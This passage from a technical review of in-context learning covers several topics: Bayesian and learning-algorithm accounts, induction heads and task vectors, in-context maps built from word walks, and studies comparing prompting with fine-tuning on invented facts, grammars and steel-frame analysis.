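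Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit, or set of cooperating parts, behind each method. In the counting circuit, the first layer records which symbol came before each position. The second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them. Researchers call this circuit an induction head and have also found it in large language models. To identify a table, the network turns each neighboring pair of symbols into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the whole sequence. Later parts of the network use this average as a label for the task to retrieve the right table. When the researchers took the average from a sequence made with one table and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence made with another, the network's predictions followed the first table.

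Two thresholds separate the outcomes in these networks:

| Number of training tables | What the network ends up doing |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises, and never learns to count pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns to count pairs, then memorises if training continues |
| Above about 7,000 | Goes on counting pairs |

The lower threshold arises because the memorising and counting circuits compete, and whichever is useful first holds back the other. Memorising takes longer when there are more tables, while the counting circuit takes about the same time to form regardless. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the learning of the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by telling the network which table was in use raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can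 store and retrieve. The researchers had to estimate its value by extrapolating from shorter training runs, and a second method put it nearer 5,000.

The circuits' roles can overlap. In a simplified network that could not form an induction head, the averaging circuit also learned to handle new tables if the average was long enough to hold a whole table and the training was varied enough. The same parts can thus serve recognition or learning, which may be one reason experiments on large models often find a mixture of the two.

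### What a description is worth in examples

Most of this work uses prompts that contain only examples, but people usually tell a model what they want. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the Bayesian account to prompts that include a description of the task, and measures how many examples the description is worth. For example, a description is worth ten examples if a prompt with the description and n examples gives the same error as a prompt with n + 10 examples and no description.

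The task is a weighted sum like Garg and colleagues', with five hidden weights that typically differ from zero by about 3, and some noise in the outputs. A description states a value for each weight. Its precision, or how specific it is, equals one divided by the variance of the true weights around the stated values. With a precision of 100, the true weights typically lie within 0.1 of the stated values. Its reliability is the probability that it describes the right task.

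For a reliable description with a precision of 100, the expected squared error before any examples is 5 × 0.1² = 0.05. If little is known about the weights beforehand, the lowest possible error from t examples alone is 5 / (t − 6). This reaches 0.05 when t = 106, so the description lowers the error about as much as 106 examples do.

A 10% chance that the description belongs to some other task destroys most of that value. The best a predictor can then do without examples is to multiply the stated weights by 0.9, which leaves an expected error of

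5 × [(1 − 0.9²) × 10 + 0.9² × 0.01] ≈ 9.5

About 4.7 examples would do as well. More precision cannot help, because almost all of the error comes from the first term, which does not depend on it. Examples can help, since they let the predictor check whether the description fits:

| Description with a precision of 100 | Worth before any example | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 106 | 103 |
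| 90% reliable | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Reliable, but covers only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

A reliable but vague description, with a precision of about 0.5, is also worth 4.7 examples at the start. After 100 examples it is worth less than half an example, because the examples have already supplied its information. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction that may be wrong should come with demonstrations. The exact figures depend on the squared-error measure, which gives large errors heavy weight, and on the assumption that a description is entirely about either the right task or the wrong one. An outdated manual is usually wrong in only a few places, so following it can do much less harm than following a description of the wrong task.

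Small transformers trained on this task came close to the ideal. A reliable description with a precision of 10 was worth 14.3 examples to them, compared with an ideal of 16.1. But they could not infer from a description alone how reliable it was, so they relied on the reliability they had seen in training. Networks trained on 90% reliable descriptions still discounted descriptions when every one in the test was correct, and got only 60% of the possible benefit.

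### How language models compare with the ideal

Nguyen and colleagues gave six language models a simpler problem. The prompt listed numbers scattered around an unknown mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next number. Some prompts added a sentence with a likely value m for the mean and a standard deviation for how far off it might be. If that second standard deviation is 10, the description is as precise as 60²/10² = 36 examples. The ideal answer weights the description and the average ȳ of the n listed numbers accordingly:

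answer = (36m + nȳ) / (36 + n)

If m = 510 and the four numbers average 550, the ideal answer is 514. A model that used only the four numbers would output 550.

None of the five models run with reasoning off got even a third of the ideal value from this description. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B had almost exactly the same error as the ideal predictor. Claude Haiku 5.5 did clearly worse when the prompt listed only one number, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes made arithmetic errors. A control test confirmed that the best models used the stated precision rather than relying fully on every description. When the prompt understated the precision of the same descriptions, their ideal value fell from 34.6 to 13.7 examples, and the value that Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma got from them fell to between 11 and 14.

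In another test, the prompt said that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. The ideal value dropped to 5.0 examples, nearly all of it from checking the description against the listed numbers. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this value, and Haiku 5.5 reached about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 reached about one example.

These results support the Bayesian account less than the close match suggests. Weighting two estimates by their precision is a textbook formula, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can recall it and do the arithmetic. Xie and colleagues proposed the account to describe inference inside the network as it predicts the next token. When the models had to answer without writing out steps, their answers were far from the ideal, although the prompt contained all the information they needed. The problem was also artificial,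 because real instructions seldom state their precision, and a model has to infer from the wording how reliable they are.

### Order as a test of the Bayesian account

Lu and colleagues found that reordering the demonstrations in a prompt can change a language model's accuracy. Order should make no difference to a Bayesian learner if the demonstrations are independent samples of one task, because the learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each demonstration, and a product is the same in any order. These models therefore cannot be doing exact Bayesian inference over independent examples.

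A related test checks whether a learner's predictions stay the same on average when it sees examples drawn from those predictions. Suppose it gives label A a probability of 0.6 for some future case. One more such example may raise or lower that probability, but the average should still be 0.6, because any predictable change should already be part of the estimate. Statisticians call this the martingale property. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes found that language models violate it, and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

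Both objections depend on the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. Order does carry information in ordinary text, so it is reasonable for a model trained to predict text to treat the last line of a prompt differently from the first. In Xie and colleagues' own small networks, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four demonstrations were reordered. Their theory can accommodate this because it describes inference about sequences and guarantees the right answer only as the number of demonstrations grows. But if the model's prior can include any assumptions about order, almost any sensitivity to order could count as Bayesian, and the theory loses much of its predictive power.

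Small networks trained on data with no meaningful order behave as this defence implies. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to decide which of two sources a point came from, given labeled examples from both. Removing all position information hardly changed the accuracy (78.2% against 78.3%), while shuffling the labels reduced it to chance. The order effects in language models therefore more likely come from the text they are trained on than from an inability of transformers to ignore order.

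Order effects neither support nor refute the learning-algorithm account, because it does not specify which algorithm a language model uses. A gradient step that sums over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but an algorithm that updates after each example can depend on their order.

Changing the task halfway through a prompt tests both accounts in a different way. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers some examples of a linear rule, then examples of a quadratic one, and asked for a prediction under the quadratic rule. The more linear examples came first, the worse the predictions were. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. Networks trained on linear rules first and quadratic rules afterwards recovered fastest, and networks trained on a random mixture were the least robust. This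 "stickiness" need not be a failure to learn, because a Bayesian who assumed that every prompt contains a single task would also keep giving weight to the early examples. That assumption was true of the networks' training data, in which no sequence switched tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Earlier researchers had called generalising networks non-Bayesian because the ideal response to a fixed list of training tasks is to memorise it. But if the learner has a built-in preference for simple solutions, generalising becomes the ideal response in some conditions. Wurgaft and colleagues' account is more convincing than most because, once three constants were fixed, it predicted when networks would change strategy, and that prediction could have been wrong.

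### How far the toy results reach

The small models show that a transformer with fixed weights can work out a rule that was not in its training data, so the architecture does not limit in-context learning to recognizing rules learned in training. Most other conclusions from these models need more care when applied to large language models.

Researchers trained most of the small networks only on the kind of problem they later tested. Garg and colleagues trained theirs only to fit weighted sums, whereas a language model learns to predict text, of which neat lists of examples are a small part. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and Chlon and Huang describe both main accounts as theories of stylised models.

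The rules that small networks learn can also be approximations that work only near the training data. In one of Chaudhry and Gadkari's tasks, a network had to tell apart two clouds of points whose shared center moved from problem to problem. Within the training range, the network's output had a correlation of 0.86 with the ideal statistic. When the center moved much further than it had in training, the correlation fell to 0.57. Within the training range, the network's accuracy was about six percentage points below the ideal. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because the ideal classifier was given the clouds' true positions and the network had to estimate them.

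The thresholds are even harder to apply to large language models. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text, or whether a returns procedure and a recipe are two tasks or variations on one. A language model might be far above the threshold for generalising with some kinds of rule and far below it for others. That would fit the uneven results on unfamiliar material, where the same model can apply a new plural rule but fail to combine it with a second rule. It would also mean that a user cannot tell from a model's success with one new rule whether it will learn a different kind of rule from its context.

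## Studies of what happens inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while processing a prompt and change them before it answers. This lets them check whether large language models contain the mechanisms that small trained networks develop. They have found parts that copy earlier patterns, compact representations of whole tasks, and representations of structures that exist only in the prompt. A model can form a representation of such a structure but fail to use it until it is given demonstrations.

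### Attention heads, probes and interventions

Each layer of a transformer has parallel attention units called heads. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. Each head scores the earlier positions in its own way and retrieves information from them. The layer then adds this information to the list of numbers at the current position. One head may always retrieve information from the previous token, while another retrieves it from earlier uses of the same word.

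A probe is a simple formula that estimates a fact about the prompt from the lists of numbers inside the model. To test whether a list h contains information about a film review's tone, a researcher can fit multipliers w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for good reviews and negative for bad ones. If the formula also works on new reviews, the lists contain that information, though the model may not use it.

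To find out whether it does, researchers intervene. In ablation, they replace the output of a head with something uninformative, such as its average over many prompts. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity. In patching, they run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then copy part of the activity from the clean run into the corrupted run. They usually report the share of the difference that the patch restores:

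effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If accuracy is 90% on clean prompts, 10% on corrupted ones and 70% after patching, the effect is 60/80, or 0.75.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

Induction heads, which also appear in small networks that learn to count symbol pairs, complete a repeated sequence: after A B ... A, they make B more likely. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

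1. At the first "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into the list. The list now records both "Dursley" and the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer compares the current token with these records and finds a match at "Dursley".
3. The later head, which is the induction head, brings back the identity of the matching token. This raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

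Without the first step, the list at "Dursley" would contain no information about "Mrs" for the later head to match. Ordinary one-layer transformers therefore cannot form induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

Literal copying would not be enough to sort the repair shop's messages, because every label follows an arrow and a search for what came after earlier arrows finds both "mib" and "tol". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that large models also contain heads that match more loosely, looking for something similar to A and predicting something similar to B. They suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning.

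"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes attention heads, in a model with 13 billion weights, that match related text as well as exact repeats. One head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines built from four templates, each line ending in a number that identified its template. It matched "January bird" mainly with "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not with "grey bird", which shares a word. About 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

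Most of their other evidence came from tracking 34 models during training. They measured in-context learning as the model's prediction error at the 50th token of a passage minus its error at the 500th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th.

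The timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the network design to let a head use the previous token directly. One-layer models then developed the ability too, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. The team did not run this test on its largest models and rates its evidence there as only "medium" and correlational.

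Induction heads work on new material, which favours the learning-algorithm account. But the measure Olsson and colleagues used covers anything that makes later text easier to predict, including repeated names. Few-shot tasks also often require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Codes for a whole task

Two 2023 studies, by Hendel et al. and Todd et al., separately reported that models condense demonstrations into a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the task. Hendel et al. take their "task vector" directly from the last position of a few-shot prompt, while Todd et al. build their "function vector" by combining the outputs of selected attention heads at that position. Inserting either vector while the model processes a new input can make it perform the task without demonstrations.

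Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, adapted Todd and colleagues' method to 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. If the task is to name a country's capital, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts with ten correct examples each, and average the output of each head.
2. Shuffle the answers within the prompts, so that "Greece" might go with "Beijing".
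3. Insert one head's average output while the model processes a shuffled prompt. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.
4. Average these scores over many tasks, take the 2% of heads with the highest averages, and add up their average outputs for the capital task. The sum is its function vector.

In most of the models, adding the vector about a third of the way through the layers restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. This test is slightly easier than one with no examples, because a shuffled prompt still shows what kind of answer to give.

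A vector for naming capitals doesn't need to contain "Cairo", because the model already has that answer in its weights. Such a vector works like the task label that Gibson and colleagues found in small networks, and it fits the Bayesian account. But a vector could also hold the result of fitting a new rule, so finding one doesn't rule out the learning-algorithm account.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used interventions to trace how Gemma-2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, assembles task information from separate examples. The lower layers form a representation of each example that also reflects the examples before it, which might partly explain why the order of examples matters. The model then combines these representations.

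Yin and Steinhardt also compared induction heads with function-vector heads by ablating up to 20% of a model's heads and testing few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test but spared heads that ranked in the top 2% for the other mechanism. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

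Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from how in-context learning is measured. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads reduced the difference in error between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. The two types of head may have a common origin. In the training runs that Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

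*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether models need to learn copying before they can learn other tasks from examples. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the training text. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals, it scored 19.5% with five examples, while the ordinary model scored 20.6%. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

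These scores are low and come from small models, and the training weakened copying without eliminating it. Still, they make it unlikely that few-shot learning in general depends on strong induction heads. Copying may matter more when the answer is one of a few labels in the prompt, as in the repair shop example. On three sentence-level tasks where the right answer could appear among the examples, the ordinary model scored 39.2% and the altered one 9.4%.

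### A few dozen directions out of thousands

A function vector is a single list of numbers, but related tasks may differ in several respects. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that distinguishes a family of tasks. They used Llama-3-8B, whose lists have 4,096 numbers, and prompts built from factual relations. They also used corrupted prompts, in which the examples no longer agreed on one relation.

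A list of 4,096 numbers can vary in 4,096 independent directions, and a subspace is what a smaller set of directions spans. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a list within a chosen subspace. Patching that part alone means replacing the corrupted list with

h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

Patching 68 to 73 directions, under 2% of the total, restored 78.8% of the difference in accuracy between clean and corrupted prompts. Patching all the other directions restored none of it. Random subspaces of the same size and subspaces taken from other tasks had little effect. Inserting the activity for a different relation shifted the model's answers toward that relation.

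The result is good evidence that much of the task information in these prompts is compact. It does not distinguish between the two formal accounts, because the Bayesian answer and ridge regression also coincide in Tang and colleagues' simplified mathematical model. Their theory also implies that the error in estimating a task depends mainly on how many directions the tasks vary in, not on the length of the list. That could help explain why a few examples are often enough. But the experiment used families of tasks chosen for their shared structure, and a task such as following a company's returns procedure might not fit into 70 directions.

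### Maps built from a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave models a structure that existed only in the prompt, unlike factual relations, which are familiar from pretraining. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk on this grid, a long list in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to continue the list with a valid neighbour, though the prompt never mentioned a grid.

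The researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's internal lists for each word and plotted them in the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the words arranged themselves into the grid. To measure the fit, the team added up the squared distances between the lists of neighbouring words:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j

The energy is the sum of the squared distances between the internal positions of neighbouring words. For three words in a row, apple–sand–math, it is 1 + 1 = 2 if their positions are 1, 2 and 3, and 4 + 1 = 5 if they are 1, 3 and 2. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues suggest that the model carries out an implicit optimisation, which would favour the learning-algorithm account.

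The model retained the words' old meanings. When the days of the week were arranged in a scrambled ring, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. Even so, the model followed the new ring when given enough context.

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the accuracy in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be its neighbour, so an induction head can give a valid answer without a map. Ablating the heads in induction circuits substantially reduced performance. Park and colleagues had compared Llama with a model that copies a neighbour once it has seen the current word once or twice, and found that Llama's accuracy rose along a different curve. But an induction head might need more than two occurrences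 to work reliably. The map could be a by-product of copying, because the first step of induction adds information about the previous word to each list, and in a walk the previous word is always a neighbour.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama both copies patterns from its context and infers the structure behind them. They mixed walks on a grid of 16 words with walks on a ring of the same words. When the two were mixed equally, the model represented both maps in separate directions, whereas they would expect pure copying to produce a single blend. The model also settled on the ring sooner than on the grid, which has 50% more links. They take this as a sign of a Bayesian learner that starts with a preference for simple structures.

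Their patching experiments are less decisive. Copying late-layer activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt moved the model's predictions almost entirely to the grid. It also raised the scores of neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown together. But the grid prompt had probably shown those pairs many times, so the model may already have worked out its answer by copying before the late layers. The patch would then have transferred a finished answer rather than a map. Steering is a better test because the researchers computed the direction from other prompts. It recovered 45% of the difference, while control directions did almost nothing, but it had much less effect on the pairs that the prompt had not shown.

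### Having a map and using it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with pairs of words related by a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and then gave the model a new word to apply the rule to. The model could not solve this task by copying, because words two steps apart on the grid are never adjacent in a walk.

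Four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights did poorly, scoring about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid, although their internal representations reflected the layout. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of these models exceeded 75%, so they could infer the rule from the pairs. Lepori and colleagues call these unused maps of the layout "inert". OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason before answering, did better when the words formed a line but failed on grids. Both formal accounts assume that a model uses what it has inferred, so neither predicts these failures.

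Demonstrations can close part of this gap. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed solved puzzles before the question. Each had its own walk, its own pairs for "two steps to the right" and an answer. The puzzles assigned fruit names to new places each time, so a solved puzzle could show how to use a walk to answer, but not where any fruit was in the question. Accuracy rose with the number of solved puzzles for all five grid shapes the team tested. In the Qwen3 models, it rose even when the solved puzzles used different shapes from the question.

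To find out what had changed, Matsutani and colleagues fitted a probe that converts each fruit's list into a few coordinates z, two for most shapes, and predicts whether fruits u and v are neighbours:

p(neighbours) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

Here β is a fitted constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. The probe worked about equally well with anywhere from 0 to 32 demonstrations, so the demonstrations had not made the map clearer. They had moved it, since a probe fitted to prompts with demonstrations could not recover the map from prompts without them. Demonstrations also increased the model's attention to the walk relative to the pairs.

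The intervention test removed the map from the model's activity and measured the damage to the right answer. As a control, the researchers made changes of the same size in random directions. They repeated the removal up to 20 times, because one round can leave traces that later layers restore. For Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid, the log probability of the right answer fell by:

| Demonstrations | Map removed | Random directions removed |
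|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Without demonstrations, removing the map did less harm than removing random directions, but with 16 demonstrations it did twice as much. Relative to this control, the harm from removing the map rose in all 15 combinations of three models and five shapes, and the rise was statistically significant in 12.

This supports the claim that demonstrations made the models rely more on the map, but less directly than the count suggests. The harm from removing the map grew in only eight of the 15 cases, while the harm from random changes shrank in all 15, which accounts for much of the effect. The conclusion therefore depends on random changes being a fair measure of how fragile the model is in general.

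A shortcut also explains a good part of the gain in accuracy. On a four-by-four grid, every fruit belongs to exactly one "two steps to the right" pair. The six pairs in the question and the new fruit rule out 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that has learned to avoid them can guess among the remaining three. When the team scrambled the walk in the question, which destroys the map, the Qwen3 models did almost as well.

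Stronger models gained more than this shortcut can explain. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, even though the researchers had turned its reasoning off and asked for a single word. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus all did clearly worse with a scrambled walk. These results describe only behaviour, because the researchers could not inspect the three models' internal activity.

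The solved puzzles seem to have taught the models a procedure, or perhaps only shown them that the pairs referred to the walk. A Bayesian learner could benefit in the second way, by giving more probability to tasks that use the walk. Either way, the solved puzzles helped the models use information they had already extracted from the question. Solved cases from other situations also improved results on grid puzzles, the board game Othello and choosing actions on unfamiliar websites. A user whose model handles an unfamiliar document badly may therefore get better answers by adding solved cases based on other documents.

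### What an intervention does not establish

A successful intervention shows that changing the model's activity can alter its answer, but not that the model normally reaches its answer in the same way. Tang and colleagues note that patching a subspace can steer a model even if the model does not ordinarily use that subspace. Their controls make this less likely in their own experiment, but they do not claim to have found the whole circuit.

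An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because other parts of a network can compensate for damage. If removing a head changes nothing, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have taken over its function. Either could explain Yin and Steinhardt's finding that large models can do without most induction heads. Şahin and colleagues' training experiment helps because it suppressed copying throughout training, but this also gave the model time to develop a substitute.

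Most of these experiments also used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt found that the relative importance of two mechanisms changed between 70 million and 7 billion weights, so a mechanism found in a small open model may matter more or less in a much larger one. Reasoning models can also write an inferred layout into their context and work from that text, which a probe of the lists computed during the walk would miss.

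## Comparisons of examples in the prompt with further training

A user who can only prompt a model has to fit everything a task requires into the context, while someone who can fine-tune it can also train it on thousands of examples. In direct comparisons, neither approach is always better. Prompting often works as well as training or better for new facts, or when there are only a handful of examples. Training can work much better when a skill takes thousands of examples to learn.

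### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a fair comparison, fine-tuning and in-context learning use the same starting model, examples and test cases, and researchers choose the settings for each with similar care. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that many earlier studies did not meet these conditions. Some that favoured fine-tuning had used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples, while some that favoured in-context learning had fine-tuned for only one pass over the data, which was probably too little.

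Computing is the hardest thing to equalise, because fine-tuning uses a lot of it once, while a long prompt adds to the computing needed for every request. Ghosh and colleagues matched the data and compared each method at its best setting, but did not try to match the computing.

The formula that Chlon and Huang derived for the benefit of a context also limits how much training can add. A transformer keeps everything from examples that fit in its context window, so it misses only what it fails to use, the decoding loss. Fine-tuning on the same examples cannot gain more than everything they could teach, and therefore:

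advantage of fine-tuning ≤ what the model fails to use from its context

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this unused part was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, as fine-tuning's advantage showed. The limit implies that when the examples fit in the context, fine-tuning can have little advantage over a model that uses its context well.

### New facts, forwards and backwards

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. One dataset, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, has 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description. In the test, the model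 sees the description and must choose which of four names fits it.

The model answered correctly almost every time when the whole dataset was in its context. After fine-tuning on the same data, it almost never did, although guessing would score 25%. It always chose names that had followed a description in training, which none of the correct names had done.

Much of this failure comes from how training works. Training on a sentence of the form "A is B" adjusts the weights to raise p(B | A), the probability of the description given the name. It does not raise p(A | B), which the test requires. When the sentence is in the context, the model can look up either half from the other.

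Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by changing the training. They hid parts of each sentence and had the model fill them in, so that it sometimes had to produce the name from the description. Google's Gemma-3 4B then got 45% of the reversed celebrity questions right, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When they never hid the name, the score fell to zero. Even the models that succeeded seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately, because their internal representations of the two were far apart.

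Lampinen and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the prompt over fine-tuning on 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The nonsense words may be part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the in-context score considerably. On syllogisms, where the model had to combine "All glon are yomp" with "All troff are glon", the prompt did much better than fine-tuning.

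Their richest test described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning overall, but less clearly. Fine-tuning succeeded on some reversals in this test, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answers. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact. On the largest datasets, the team put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because longer contexts confused the model. The prompt therefore did better with less material. However, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on some questions, including syllogisms.

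Lampinen and colleagues argue that the missing conclusions are already implicit in the training data, but a model needs more computation to make them usable. To test this, they had the model read the data in its context and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning set. In many tests, fine-tuning on the larger set worked as well as putting the data in the prompt, and sometimes it worked better. Someone with access to the weights can therefore overcome much of fine-tuning's weakness, but this method still uses in-context learning to produce the extra training data.

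The team also ran a preliminary test on a procedure instead of facts, using invented rules for rewriting formulas, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ. With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning. With more examples, the results from prompting changed little, while those from fine-tuning kept improving.

### Reasoning as a partial remedy

Fine-tuned models may do better if they can write out the facts they recall before they answer. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about invented categories. They then trained it to reason about what it had learned, first on sample solutions from another model and then by rewarding correct answers to 974 practice questions.

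On syllogisms, the reasoning model did nearly as well as a model with all the documents in its context. It also did well on a second set of 7,140 documents that the practice questions never covered. The earlier remedy, adding written inferences to the training data, gave no benefit on this set. The reasoning model had evidently learned a general way of using stored facts, so reasoning is the more practical remedy for someone who keeps adding new material.

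The model still had difficulty with direct reversals. When asked to name a "record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken", it went through the celebrities it remembered and compared each one's description with the question. This sometimes works because the model recalls each description from a name, the direction it was trained on. But it must produce the right name and recall the description correctly, and its accuracy stayed well below the in-context result. The dataset had only 120 names, and this search would be much harder among thousands.

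### Learning a grammar from strings

Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods on patterns instead of facts. They invented languages whose sentences are strings of symbols built by rules. One rule turns a symbol into "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and higher rules combine such pieces into longer strings. The models received only sample strings, with no instructions.

The test asks whether a model gives valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones that differ from the language by a single edit. The score is:

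AUC = p(a random valid string ranks above a random invalid one)

The study covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, scored on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512 strings, brought all of them above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the context, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral.

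Those figures exaggerate the gap because the two methods used different numbers of strings. But fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods had the same strings, and its lead grew with more strings. In-context learning came close in three models with about 7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2 families. It was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols, and did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining.

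Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules after the model had learned it. The two methods then performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

These results are compatible with those on invented facts. A fact is stated in a single sentence, and the difficulty is using it in a new way, whereas a grammar has to be inferred from many strings. Training can make many small adjustments until the model's probabilities match those strings. Ghosh and colleagues did not test models trained to follow instructions, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a current assistant.

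### Thirty-two steel frames against thousands

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, chose a task that requires weighing several facts at once. The model reads a description of a steel building frame, with its columns, braces, damage and sideways load, and has to find the storey that deforms most. For storey k, with height h and sideways movement u at each floor, the deformation is:

δₖ = (uₖ − uₖ₋₁) / hₖ

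An engineering program calculates the correct answer. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on frames of three or four storeys and tested it on 150 frames of five or six. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 150 frames, with and without solved examples, and tried a simple formula that divides the force on each storey by an estimate of its stiffness.

| Method | Share of frames correct |
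|---|---|
| Random guess | about 0.18 |
| Simple formula | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no examples | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 32 solved examples | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B after its first round of training | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B after all its training | 0.73 |

The drop with 32 examples amounts to ten frames and could be chance, but there is no sign that the examples helped. The fully trained model scored 0.30 higher than Opus 4.8 with examples. Li and colleagues describe the comparison as 32 examples against about 4,000 structures, which understates the training because the final model was also trained on harder frames and on questions about alterations to a frame. However, its lead was already 0.23 after the first round, which used about 3,800 structures.

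Training on thousands of frames worked only when the training answers contained the right information. A test on easier frames kept the same descriptions but changed what the model had to predict. Training it to rank the storeys raised its score from 0.30 to 0.74, while training it to predict only whether a frame passed a safety limit gave a score of 0.32. Someone who has only pass-or-fail records would therefore gain little from access to the weights.

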